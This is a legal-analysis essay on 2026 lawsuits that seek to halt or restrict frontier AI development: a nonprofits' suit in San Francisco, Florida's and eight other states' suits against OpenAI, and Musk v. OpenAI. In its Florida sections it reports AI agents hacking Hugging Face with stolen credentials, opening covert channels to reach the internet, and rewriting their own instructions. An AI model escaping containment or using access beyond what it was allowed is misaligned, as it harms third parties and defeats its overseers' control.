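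The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the dangers of each company's models, according to an AP report carried by Boston 25 News. EconoTimes attributes the claim to Irreplaceable in particular. Whether this diversion is a loss of money or property depends on *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023).

The California Medical Association, which represents doctors, objected to a policy under which the insurer Aetna disciplined doctors who sent patients to providers outside its network. The association's staff spent 200 to 250 hours investigating the policy, advising doctors and writing to regulators. Aetna argued that an organization does not lose money when its employees do the work it pays them to do. The California Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, reasoning that staff time costs money and that the association would have used those hours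 for something else.

Under the court's conditions, the organization must have a genuine mission that existed before the dispute, the practice must threaten that mission, and the money must go to something other than the lawsuit and preparation for it. The association could not have relied on its doctors' losses instead, because the same court had ruled in 2009 that an organization cannot sue under this law for harm to its members alone.

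A year later, in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected nearly the same argument from the anti-abortion groups. The groups said the agency's relaxed rules on mifepristone had forced them to divert resources from their other work to studies, petitions to the agency and public education. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that an organization "cannot spend its way into standing" by gathering information and campaigning against the defendant's action, because otherwise any group could challenge almost any federal policy by spending a single dollar to oppose it.

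Both courts addressed *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), in which a landlord's agents lied to Black apartment-seekers about vacancies. A housing organization could sue because the lies interfered with its counseling and referral service. Lower federal courts came to read *Havens* as giving standing to any organization that diverted resources to oppose a defendant's conduct, and the California court's rule resembles that reading. Kavanaugh confined *Havens* to its facts, reasoning that the landlord had directly damaged the organization's core business, much as a manufacturer damages a shop by supplying it with defective goods.

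In California, therefore, an organization's reaction to a threat can be the injury if it cost something. In federal court, the defendant must have damaged the organization's activities, and the cost of reacting is not enough by itself. Suppose a charity that teaches schools about computer security loses or spends $80,000 because of Meridian's AI agents.

| What the $80,000 was for | Unfair Competition Law | Federal court |
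|---|---|---|
| Staff time spent warning schools about the agents, taken from other projects | Probably counts | Probably does not count |
| Campaigning on AI that the charity had already budgeted for | Probably does not count | Does not count |
| Research and drafting for the lawsuit | Does not count | Does not count |
| Rebuilding the charity's teaching website after an agent wiped it | Counts | Counts |

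The budgeted campaign may be a problem for the Alliance for Secure AI, because a group that exists to work on AI cannot as easily claim that AI diverted it from its work. Heat Initiative and Public Citizen have wider missions and may find it easier to show a diversion of resources. One plaintiff with a proven loss would probably be enough to keep the case going.

The nonprofits must also show a loss caused by each company's conduct. Every incident with a named victim on the complaint's first page involves OpenAI or Anthropic. Google, Meta and SpaceX may each argue that Irreplaceable would have spent the same hours on AI risk even if that company had never trained a model. Time sheets rarely record which developer's conduct prompted an employee's work.

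The defendants' most ambitious argument would be that *Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* has undermined *Aetna*. Proposition 64 states that voters meant to require an injury under the standing rules of the U.S. Constitution, and the U.S. Supreme Court has now said what those rules require of organizations. The nonprofits can answer that voters in 2004 adopted the federal rules as people then understood them, and that *Aetna* rests on the words "money or property", which Article III does not contain. A San Francisco trial judge has to follow *Aetna*, and only the California Supreme Court could change the rule, so this dispute probably matters on appeal.

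California's rule may be too generous. Kavanaugh's worry about the single dollar applies to it with some force, since an advocacy group can nearly always identify staff hours it would have spent elsewhere. But the federal separation-of-powers argument is weaker here, because the California legislature wrote the Unfair Competition Law, and the voters decided who may sue under it and could vote to tighten the rule.

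### Moving the case to federal court

Defendants can often move a state case to federal court, which is called removal. The companies might want to do this because federal judges have been unfriendly to suits like Hunt's, but the usual grounds for removal look narrow.

A defendant can remove a case between citizens of different states to federal court, but generally not if any defendant the plaintiff has properly joined and served is a citizen of the state where the plaintiff sued. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all have their headquarters in California. A defendant can also remove a claim based on federal law, but the nonprofits pleaded only a California claim. Removal might still be possible if that claim depended on a substantial and disputed point of federal law, for instance if the nonprofits relied on the federal computer-crime statute instead of California's. A federal defense,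 such as the argument that federal law overrides state law, is not enough.

Companies that act under the direction of a federal officer can also try to move a case to federal court, and AI developers with government contracts might do so. Oil companies tried this in a climate case that San Mateo County brought against them in 2017. Judge Chhabria, who later dismissed the *Cousart* complaint, sent the case back to state court in 2018. The oil companies appealed and lost, but the case did not return to state court until 2023, five years after his order. A delay like that would matter a great deal in a suit to freeze a technology that changes every few months.

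If the AI companies do get the case into federal court and then argue that the nonprofits lack standing there, they would probably be right under *Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine*, but they would gain little. Federal law requires a judge who finds no jurisdiction over a removed case to remand it, meaning send it back to state court. The Ninth Circuit applied that rule in *Polo v. Innovations International* (2016), where the trial judge had wrongly dismissed the case instead. The company that removes a case must also show that the federal court has jurisdiction, so it would have to argue first that the nonprofits have standing and then that they do not. A parking company tried this in *Collier v. SP Plus* (2018), and the federal appeals court in Chicago ordered the case back to state court and criticized the company for wasting everyone's time.

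The nonprofits' weak federal standing therefore protects their choice of state court. Adding Hugging Face as a plaintiff would mostly solve the special-injury problem, but it would also give a federal judge a much better reason to keep the case if the companies managed to remove it.

Even if the plaintiffs won in state court, the U.S. Supreme Court could still review the case. *ASARCO v. Kadish*, which confirmed that states set their own standing rules, also held that a defendant who loses in state court can ask the Supreme Court to review a federal question, because the judgment itself injures the defendant. AI companies under a freeze would certainly have such an injury, and could raise free speech or the limits on a state's power over interstate commerce.

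### Would a freeze work?

Suing five companies together answers most of OpenAI's objection in *Hunt* that its rivals would carry on. But an injunction binds only the parties, the people who work for them, and others who knowingly help them break it, so it would not reach a sixth American company, a new company that former employees founded independently, or a laboratory in China.

If the best outside developer is nine months behind on November 12 and keeps up its pace, it will reach the frozen level the following August, or sooner if it hires the engineers the five companies no longer need. From then on, the most capable model in the world will belong to someone the San Francisco judge has no power over. The freeze still gives developers and legislators nine months, which might be valuable if they use them well.

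In federal court this could be a reason to deny standing. A California judge would instead consider it when deciding whether to grant an injunction, since judges have discretion to refuse an order that would achieve nothing. That is a better time to consider it, because both sides would have had a chance to present evidence about how far behind the outsiders are, which Hunt never did.

The companies will also object that a California statute should not control what they train in data centers elsewhere. The nonprofits can answer that, at the four companies headquartered in the state, executives in California make the decisions.

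#### What counts as "more capable"

An injunction has to be clear enough for a company to know in advance what it forbids, because a company that disobeys can be punished for contempt of court. "More capable" is not that clear. Under such an order, Meridian might train a model that writes better software than its old one but does worse at biology. It might give the old model better tools and more computing time, so that the model completes tasks it used to fail. Or it might build a smaller model that performs no better but costs a tenth as much to run, so that customers can run ten times as many agents. Experts could disagree about whether any of these breaks the order. Meridian also cannot be sure how capable a model will be until it has trained it, so it might break the order by accident.

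A judge could choose a list of tests and forbid Meridian from exceeding its November 12 scores. Meridian would then have a reason to train models that do badly on those tests and well on everything else. A limit on the computing power used for training would be easier to measure, but better training methods can produce a stronger model with the same computing power.

The starting point is also difficult because the order refers to each company's most capable system, which may be unreleased. To enforce the freeze, a judge would need to examine the companies' secret models, probably with the help of an independent expert. The five companies would also have different ceilings, so the leader on November 12 would stay ahead for as long as the order lasted. A common ceiling at the leader's level would be fairer, but it would let the others keep developing until they reached it.

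The ban on AI-directed research looks easier to enforce, because nobody would need to measure intelligence. A company knows, or can find out from its logs, whether an AI system chose and ran experiments without a person's approval. The parties would argue about the word "autonomously", for example when an engineer approves 500 experiments at a time without reading them, but judges regularly handle such arguments.

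The order the nonprofits want at least avoids the main problem in *Juliana*, where the plaintiffs wanted a judge to supervise a national plan for decades, because a prohibition is simpler than a plan. The Unfair Competition Law also gives judges wide discretion over the terms of an injunction, so a judge who found the freeze unworkable could order something narrower, such as disconnecting test environments from the internet or letting outside inspectors check them. If the nonprofits win anything, a narrower order seems much more likely than a freeze.

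#### The price of an early order

The nonprofits want an immediate injunction, which a judge can grant before trial. The judge weighs how likely the plaintiffs are to win against the harm each side would suffer from a wrong decision. The size of a possible catastrophe matters in that decision, though it mostly doesn't when federal courts decide standing.

California law makes plaintiffs who obtain an early injunction promise to pay the defendants' losses, up to an amount the judge sets, if they had no right to it. They must back the promise with security, usually a bond. If a freeze cost the five companies a combined $100 million a day, an invented figure, a year's wait for trial would cost them $36.5 billion. The judge could set the bond far lower, and would have to for the nonprofits to have any chance of posting it, but the companies would object to carrying the risk. A permanent injunction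 after trial needs no such security, but it would come years later.

### Who should decide?

California judges sometimes decline to grant relief under the Unfair Competition Law when doing so would require them to make complicated policy. In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), a plaintiff accused nursing homes of employing too few nurses. A statute required at least 3.2 nursing hours per patient per day, but the appeals court still refused to hear the case. A judge would have had to decide which staff and which homes the rule covered and then monitor compliance, a job the legislature had given to a state agency. The companies will argue that "more capable" would be even harder for a judge to supervise than a numerical minimum.

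The companies can also point out that the legislature has regulated frontier AI without banning it. Under *Cel-Tech*, judges may not use the Unfair Competition Law to override the legislature's decision to permit something. But the same opinion distinguishes between making an activity lawful and merely not making it unlawful. A law that requires developers to publish their safety plans does not make everything they do afterwards lawful. The nonprofits have the stronger argument here, at least for agents that break into other people's computers.

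The nonprofits have a harder time defending the freeze itself, because a single trial judge in San Francisco would be deciding for the whole country how much risk to accept in return for better medicine and software. Their best reply is that the judge would only be applying laws that California's legislature passed, and that an activity can be a nuisance even if it is very profitable. They also note that nobody else has acted. Several of the companies signed a White House accord on September 29, 2026, but EconoTimes reports that it sets no mandatory timeline and no penalties. Congress has not regulated the technology, although the AP report suggests that this may change now that Democrats have won control.

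### The defendants' answers

Bot Mutiny looked for court filings on November 13 and found neither a response from the companies nor a ruling. Meta declined to comment, and the other companies did not immediately reply to reporters. The press does not appear to have reported a ruling since. That is unsurprising, because a defendant in a California court has 30 days after receiving a complaint to respond or to remove the case to federal court. Even a company that received the papers on the day of filing has until December 14.

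Anthropic will probably respond first with a demurrer, California's version of a motion to dismiss. The court may not settle standing at that stage, because *Aetna* depended on evidence about staff hours, and judges usually consider evidence later.

Some of the companies' public statements will make a defense harder. Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and SpaceX's Elon Musk voiced support in October for an industrywide slowdown, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. They can hardly tell a judge that slowing down would be absurd, but they can say they want a slowdown that includes their competitors, which a San Francisco court cannot deliver. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has been more skeptical. In an August post that Athrappully quotes, he called it "inherently problematic" to claim that only an extreme concentration of power can make AI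 safe, and he predicted that AI would spread prosperity and health. Meta will probably make that argument if the judge weighs harm against usefulness.

AI users in Florida and California have also sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, alleging that they broke competition law by publicly agreeing to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow development together, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. A company that stops development because a judge orders it to has a good defense to that charge, but one that settles with the nonprofits and agrees to a freeze alongside its rivals has a weaker defense, since a settlement is still an agreement among competitors. So a company that privately wanted to slow down might have a reason to let the nonprofits win in court.

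## Florida v. OpenAI: suits by state governments

Unlike the San Francisco nonprofits, a state attorney general does not have to show that AI developers cost the plaintiff money. On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI when its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued five OpenAI companies and Sam Altman personally in Highlands County. Before eight other states followed in October, Uthmeier asked the county court for a much bolder order, which would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and approval.

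### The June complaint

Uthmeier's office had reviewed the ChatGPT logs of the man accused of shooting eight people, two of them fatally, at Florida State University in April 2025. In Florida's complaint, Uthmeier blames ChatGPT for violence and suicides, and for addiction and declining mental skills among teenagers. Four of the ten claims rely on the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, a consumer-protection law. The other six are negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. OpenAI has denied responsibility for the shooting and described ChatGPT as "a general-purpose tool", according to Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*.

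Some of the evidence concerns broken safety promises. Tamlyn Hunt wanted a judge to make OpenAI keep its promise to devote 20 percent of its resources to safety research. Uthmeier alleges that the team doing that research received only 1 to 2 percent of the company's computing power. He also alleges that OpenAI cut the safety testing of its GPT-4o model to one week to launch it a day before Google's competing model.

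Under the Florida act, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to the consumer's detriment. OpenAI could fairly answer that consumers don't choose a chatbot by the company's research budget. That answer is weaker for commitments about testing, because parents might well care whether a company properly tested a product before offering it to their children. So a state may be able to enforce some published safety commitments that no resident could enforce alone.

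A product can be defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. In the defective design claim, Uthmeier counts human extinction among the dangers that OpenAI and Altman have acknowledged. He quotes a 2015 blog post in which Altman wrote that a superhuman machine might wipe people out through indifference. This argument is clever but not very persuasive, because Altman was describing a future machine and the claim is about a chatbot already on sale. The warnings are better evidence that OpenAI knew why testing mattered.

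In June Florida asked the court for damages, warnings, limits on collecting data from children under 13, and up to $10,000 for each willful violation. It did not then ask the court to halt new models. In a similar state case against Meta, a New Mexico jury found 75,000 violations and imposed $375 million in penalties, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. The same number of violations at Florida's maximum would come to $750 million.

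### Why the state needs no injury of its own

The Florida act lets the attorney general's department seek an injunction against anyone who has broken the act, is breaking it or is likely to break it, without having to show injury. A private person must be "aggrieved" to seek an injunction and must have suffered a loss to seek damages. The state can also sue to end a public nuisance without showing the special injury that private plaintiffs normally need.

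States also have an older source of authority, *parens patriae* (Latin for "parent of the country"), which lets a government sue to protect the welfare of its residents. The leading modern case is *Alfred L. Snapp & Son v. Puerto Rico* (1982), in which Puerto Rico accused Virginia apple growers of favoring foreign workers over Puerto Ricans. Fewer than 800 temporary jobs were at stake, but the Supreme Court let the case proceed because a government has its own interest in the physical and economic well-being of its people. To sue on this basis, a government must represent more than the interests of a few individuals, and the harm must affect a substantial part of its population.

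Hunt lost partly because every resident of Hawaii shared the harms he described, but a state that sues as *parens patriae* needs a widely shared harm.

To establish standing in federal court, Massachusetts had needed both its loss of coastline and the extra consideration that judges then gave to states. Florida sued in its own state court, where Article III does not apply, and Uthmeier says he has wide discretion to bring common-law claims in the public interest.

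The attorney general has authority to sue, but he must still prove damage where it is part of the claim. To win money for negligence or defective design, Florida must show what the state or its residents lost and address causation for each death it relies on. Residents also depend on the attorney general's choices. If he settles for a fine and a warning label, a Floridian who mainly fears escaped AI agents cannot make him continue the suit.

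### Ten weeks in federal court

OpenAI moved the case to federal court on July 2, pointing to Florida's claim about children's data, which borrows its standards from the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act. It could not rely on the parties being citizens of different states, because federal law does not treat a state as a citizen.

Florida had reason to avoid suing directly under that act. In an earlier case against Meta, a federal judge ruled that such suits generally belong where the defendant is located, according to Bloomberg Government's *Florida AG Unable to Shift Meta Child Privacy Case to Home Turf*. For OpenAI, that would be San Francisco. Uthmeier therefore disclaimed any federal claim and treated the alleged privacy violations as one kind of unfair practice under Florida law, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen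 Cannon* (2026).

Judge Cannon accepted this argument and by September 10 had returned the case to Highlands County, holding that she had no jurisdiction over state consumer claims based on a violation of federal law, according to *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (Mealey's, 2026). The time in federal court delayed Florida's case by about ten weeks, compared with five years for San Mateo County's climate case. Altman, who lives in California, can still argue that a court in Florida lacks personal jurisdiction over him, a defense he reserved in the federal filings.

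### The motion of September 28

Uthmeier asked the county judge for a temporary injunction, an order that would last while the case continued. Besides the restriction on new models, he wants the judge to order OpenAI to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT, limit data collection from young children, stop calling the product safe, stop ChatGPT from presenting itself as human, and stop using techniques that prolong conversations.

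The new evidence came largely from OpenAI. According to WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026), the motion describes how more than 500 of the company's agents used stolen credentials to hack Hugging Face in July. Earlier, a group of agents had found a way to send each other messages through an internal program and reach the internet. OpenAI closed the gap, but a new group soon rediscovered the method. Uthmeier also cites an attack on the software developer service RubyGems, which nobody traced to OpenAI for months.

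He also quotes people inside the company. Paul Christiano, a new board member, wrote that he saw "a meaningful risk" of a catastrophic loss of control in the very near term and did not think OpenAI was on track to make that risk acceptable. Such a statement from a serving director is hard to dismiss. The motion also quotes Jacob Coxon, but he had already left his job as an OpenAI researcher, so a judge could treat his warning as an outsider's opinion.

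Uthmeier presents the order as something OpenAI requested, writing that the defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast", an allusion to Odysseus, whose sailors bound him so that he could not steer toward the Sirens. The comparison is only partly fair, because calling for rules that bind a whole industry is different from agreeing to a rule that binds one company. In its reply, quoted in WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*, OpenAI said it wanted policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". But Altman had told the United Nations Security Council five days earlier that companies should not train models unless they can make an extremely strong case that humans will keep control of them. He did not make this conditional on what competitors do, at least as the motion quotes him.

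OpenAI also said that it had paused training of its most capable models on September 25 and would resume only with more safeguards. The pause makes the order look less urgent but also less burdensome. A voluntary pause would not normally end the dispute, because the company can lift it at any time.

The state argues that it needs to show only a substantial likelihood of winning, because the legislature has already decided that these practices injure the public. A private plaintiff would normally also have to prove irreparable harm, meaning harm that money could not repair later. Florida judges may also excuse the state from posting a bond, a requirement that could be the nonprofits' biggest practical problem in California. The Highlands County judge does not appear to have ruled on the motion.

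### Where the evidence and the law diverge

The incidents in the motion are alarming, but few of them fit the claims Florida made in June. The act covers unfair conduct in "trade or commerce", which it defines as advertising, soliciting, providing, offering or distributing goods or services. An agent's escape during training is not obviously any of these activities. Hugging Face, RubyGems and the Australian government are also not Florida consumers.

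Uthmeier can answer that OpenAI trains models to sell them, and that the act lets a judge restrict a violator's future conduct. He might also cite his June allegation that OpenAI offers ChatGPT without adequate safety testing. That allegation supports an order to test products before release in Florida more strongly than an order about development. A careful judge might want the state to amend its complaint before considering a remedy that the complaint did not request.

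The act also excludes claims for personal injury or death. Florida can still seek penalties for a misleading safety advertisement, but it would have to recover damages for a killing through its negligence and product claims. OpenAI might argue that the exclusion also bars an injunction against a feared catastrophe. The state would reply that it is enforcing a rule about business practices and that the catastrophe has not yet caused any deaths.

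Public nuisance is broader but less predictable. In 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court threw out the state's $465 million nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, holding that nuisance law did not extend to making, marketing and selling a lawful drug. In 2001 a Florida appeals court rejected a county's nuisance suit against gun makers, viewing the demand for safer guns as an attempt to regulate an industry through the courts. OpenAI will surely cite the Florida ruling. Florida can point to New Mexico, where the attorney general won a $567 million order against Meta to repair the nuisance it had created.

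Some of the orders also raise a free speech problem. In August 2025 a federal judge refused Uthmeier an injunction to keep children off Snapchat because the Florida law behind it was probably unconstitutional (Bloomberg Government, *Florida Bid to Ban Kids From Snapchat Blocked by Federal Court*, 2025). The OpenAI motion rests on a general consumer law, which is less open to that challenge, but a ban on first-person language would still control what a chatbot may write.

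### A Florida order and a data center elsewhere

OpenAI is based in San Francisco, and its models need not pass through Florida until a customer there uses them. The act makes an injunction "effective throughout the state". Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* takes this to mean the order would have no force outside Florida.

The phrase may mean less than that. Florida has 20 judicial circuits, and the phrase is likely meant to make an order from a judge in one circuit valid in the other 19. Courts have long been able to order a defendant subject to their jurisdiction to act, or stop acting, in other places. But the phrase does not extend that reach, and the Constitution limits it even if Florida law does not.

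In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), farmers challenged a California law that bans the sale of pork from pigs kept in very tight confinement, wherever the pigs are raised. California imports nearly all its pork, so the law mostly affects farms in other states. The farmers argued that the Constitution forbids state laws that in practice control business in other states. All nine justices rejected that rule, and five voted to uphold the dismissal of the farmers' case. A state may generally set conditions on what companies sell there, even if producers elsewhere have to change their methods.

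The Court distinguished laws that directly regulate transactions outside the state. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996) it had also held that a state may not punish a company to change conduct that is lawful in other states.

Florida could therefore ask for two different orders. The first would forbid OpenAI to offer a model in Florida unless an independent body has approved it. Like the pork law, this order could shape the product nationwide, because OpenAI would probably get approval once and release the same model everywhere. The second, which the motion seems to request, would forbid OpenAI to train an unapproved model anywhere. It would directly control work in California or Texas that those states allow.

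An order limited to sales in Florida would be easier to defend, but it would miss the main danger described in the motion. The agents that hacked Hugging Face were in a training exercise, and OpenAI was not selling them to anyone. To get an order covering training, Uthmeier would have to show that training itself threatens Floridians, for example by proving that escaped agents had entered hospital or government computers in the state. The old interstate pollution cases recognized a state's interest in stopping harm that starts elsewhere and occurs within its borders, but he would still need evidence of the risk, much as Hillcrest Hospital would.

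A nationwide order to stop training is also open to a fair objection on democratic grounds, since voters in the other 49 states have no say in choosing the attorney general who requests it. If a judge in Highlands County can issue such an order, so can a judge in any other state. Florida replies that its own residents had no say in OpenAI's decision to expose them to the risk. That is a reason to protect Floridians, but it does not obviously justify making the decision for people in other states.

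### Eight more states

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. All are Republicans except Arizona's Kris Mayes, a Democrat. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) describes their shared theory that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that endangered children and other vulnerable users. The states also bring public nuisance claims. They want changes to ChatGPT, penalties, damages and the profits OpenAI made from young users who were harmed, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026).

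The suits also address catastrophe. Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI* reports that one of them refers to "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse" and that Kansas describes agents that hacked companies and wrote themselves new instructions. The suits seek an order on self-improving models, according to Reuters reporting relayed in Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026). That order differs from the ones that Florida and the San Francisco nonprofits want.

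| Plaintiff | What the order would stop | What would lift the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | Developing new models | Independent safeguards and approval |
| The eight states | Developing models that can improve themselves | Assurance that the models are aligned with human values |
| The San Francisco nonprofits | Developing or deploying more capable systems, and AI-run research toward them | No reported condition |

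Florida's condition is easier for a judge to verify, because the judge only has to check whether an independent reviewer has signed. But the judge would have to choose the reviewer and the standard, or OpenAI could hire someone lenient. Florida's order is also broader than necessary, because it would apply to small, harmless models as well as dangerous ones.

The eight states target the development that safety researchers fear most, but their condition is much vaguer than Florida's, because there is no agreed test for alignment with human values. The order might amount to a ban if OpenAI had to prove alignment to the judge, but it would change little if the company's own assurance were enough. The states would do better to keep their narrower target and borrow Florida's independent reviewer.

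Separate suits give the states several chances to restrict development. If each of the nine courts had a 10 percent chance of doing so, and the outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.9^9, or about 61 percent. The true figure would probably be lower, because judges read each other's rulings and the outcomes aren't independent. OpenAI still has to defend nine cases, and a single loss could affect its work nationwide if the order covered training outside the state. The company might then prefer one federal rule to nine court orders.

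### Can the federal government stop the states?

President Trump signed an order in December 2025 calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard" for AI instead of 50 state standards, according to Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*. Florida's suit conflicts with that policy, although the state's attorney general is a Republican. The administration has already tried to stop state lawsuits in another field, with little success.

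On April 30, 2025, the Justice Department sued Hawaii and Michigan to head off their climate cases, arguing that federal law overrides the states' claims. Hawaii sued the fossil fuel companies the next day, while Michigan had only announced its plans. In 2026 federal judges dismissed both federal suits for lack of standing. In *United States v. Hawaii*, the harm was hypothetical because it depended on the state winning its case and the companies then responding in ways that hurt the federal government. The plaintiffs in *Clapper* lost because their claimed harm depended on the same kind of chain of events.

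These rulings matter because the federal government is unusually well placed to interrupt a state case. The Anti-Injunction Act generally forbids federal judges to halt state court proceedings at a company's request, but the Supreme Court held in *Leiter Minerals v. United States* (1957) that this ban does not apply when the United States is the plaintiff. If the government also lacks standing, a state attorney general can usually pursue the case in state court without federal interference. Both are trial court rulings and do not bind judges elsewhere.

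The federal government would have a stronger case against Florida once a judge had halted OpenAI's training. If a federal agency was waiting for a model that OpenAI could no longer build, the agency's loss would be real and traceable to the order. The government would also have a stronger case against a state statute on frontier AI, because companies must obey a statute as soon as it takes effect, whereas a complaint only requires OpenAI to answer it.

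To win, the Justice Department would need both standing and a federal law that displaces Florida's. A president's policy preference is not such a law, but Congress could pass one. Until it does, the administration's simplest option is to file a brief supporting OpenAI in Highlands County, which does not require standing.

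## Musk v. OpenAI: enforcing a charity's safety mission

The attorneys general of California and Delaware have legal authority over OpenAI that those in Florida and elsewhere mostly lack, because they supervise the charity that controls the company. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit incorporated in Delaware and based in California. An ordinary company can drop a safety promise when its plans change, but a charity must use its assets for its stated purpose, and directors who use them for something else break a legal duty.

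OpenAI's original incorporation papers state its purpose broadly. The technology would benefit the public, the corporation would seek to make it open source "when applicable", and nobody would profit privately. The papers' statement of purpose doesn't mention safety, but the founders had agreed that it "should be a first-class requirement", according to FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, a federal ruling of January 2026. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, including through its safe development. A judge could easily apply such a duty to directors who pocketed the charity's money, but would find it much harder to apply to directors who approved a model after a week of testing when their staff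 wanted a month, because those directors can argue that a useful product also benefits humanity.

### Who may sue on a charity's behalf

If a bank mismanages an orphan's trust fund, the orphan can sue the bank. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", in the Delaware department's phrase, and charity law relies on the attorney general to sue for them. A member of the public who thinks OpenAI has neglected its mission usually can't sue, even if they are right. The rule spares charities from spending donations to defend against lawsuits by strangers, but a breach may go unpunished when the attorney general is busy or unpersuaded.

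California loosened the rule in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians* (1964). Some trustees of a college of osteopathic medicine sued because the majority was turning it into a conventional medical school. The state Supreme Court let them proceed, partly because an attorney general can't watch every charity, and held that anyone with a "sufficient special interest" may sue. The state's Corporations Code now lists who can sue over a breach of a nonprofit's charitable trust: the corporation itself, its members, officers and directors, anyone with a contractual or property interest in the assets, the attorney general, and a "relator", a private person whom the attorney general allows to sue.

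In Delaware a charity's board can also sue in the charity's name. A lone dissenting director is in a weaker position, because in *Schoon v. Smith* (2008) the Delaware Supreme Court refused to let one director of a business corporation sue on its behalf, reasoning that shareholders could do so. A charity has no shareholders, so a court might rule differently for an OpenAI director.

Donors' standing is less clear. Geeta Kohli Tewari, who teaches at Delaware Law School, told Fortune (2025) that a donor without a binding contract cannot control a nonprofit's decision to become a for-profit company.

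### Musk looks for a way in

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020 and left its board in 2018. In August 2024 he sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI in federal court in Oakland, and he later added Microsoft, a major investor. He accused them of turning a charity he had funded into a closed, profit-making business. He claimed standing under most of the categories on California's list, in some cases together with Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director.

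| Who may sue | What Musk tried | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The attorney general | Invited California's Rob Bonta to join as a plaintiff, then named him as a defendant | Bonta did not take up the case |
| A relator | Asked Bonta for permission | Bonta had not answered by March 2025 |
| A member or director | Sued on OpenAI's behalf over self-dealing | The judge dismissed the claim because he and Zilis had left |
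| A donor with a special interest | Sued over the terms of his gifts | The judge accepted his standing, but he had sued too late |

In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while Musk's case continued. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), she called it a "toss-up" whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, which was not enough for a preliminary injunction. Musk had no gift agreement, only emails. In one from 2017 he threatened to stop funding the others unless they committed to keeping OpenAI a nonprofit, and Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about that structure. OpenAI had evidence that Musk himself had considered making it a for-profit company. But the judge also wrote that if a trust existed, preventing a breach would serve the public,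 and she offered an early trial.

The judge accepted in a footnote, for the purposes of that motion, that a donor can enforce a trust he created. But a gift for a charity's general purposes creates no trust, so Musk had to prove much the same thing to establish standing as to win. The judge left that proof for trial.

Gonzalez Rogers gave fuller reasons in her January 2026 ruling. The Restatement of Trusts, a summary of the law that many judges follow, excluded donors from those who can sue to enforce a charitable trust in its 1959 version but includes them in the 2012 one. A California appeals court had also let a donor sue in *L.B. Research v. UCLA Foundation* (2005), after the university failed to fill a professorship on the donor's terms. OpenAI objected that California had never adopted the 2012 change. Gonzalez Rogers probably read the trend correctly, but the UCLA case gives her less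 support than it seems to. That donor had a written agreement, which the appeals court treated mainly as a contract, discussing trusts only as an alternative. Her reading of state law also doesn't bind California judges.

OpenAI also argued that Musk lacked Article III standing because he had donated mostly through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at another charity that give the donor an immediate tax deduction and a right to recommend grants. He no longer owned the money, so in OpenAI's view he had lost nothing. The judge disagreed because Musk had kept and used his right to advise the funds, and because OpenAI's view would significantly reduce the enforcement of many charitable trusts. The second reason is weak, because Article III requires a personal injury even when nobody else can sue, and here the attorney general still could.

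For safety, the terms of the gift matter more than either dispute. Musk said he had attached two conditions, that OpenAI be open source and that it remain a nonprofit. Neither is a safety condition, and the first might conflict with safety, since nobody can recall a dangerous model once its developer has released the weights. A donor's suit enforces the donor's terms, which may not match the public's interests.

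In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (N.D. Cal. 2026), Judge Gonzalez Rogers allowed the computer scientist Stuart Russell to testify about AI's risks and companies' incentives to ignore them. She excluded his opinion that the risks could become catastrophic because he relied on other people's estimates of the probability of extinction without adopting them as his own. Later plaintiffs who rely on expert surveys to prove a substantial risk, as the *Cousart* complaint did, may face the same objection.

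### A verdict about the calendar

The trial lasted three weeks. On May 18, 2026, nine jurors deliberated for about two hours and found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so the judge could have disagreed, but she adopted its finding and dismissed the claims.

Musk's trust claim had a three-year limit and he had filed in August 2024, so the claim failed if he knew or should have known of the alleged breach before August 2021. Altman had sent him a draft term sheet for the for-profit subsidiary in 2018 and a draft announcement of it in March 2019. In September 2020 Musk wrote that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". He argued that he had understood the full extent of the change only in 2023, when Microsoft invested another $10 billion.

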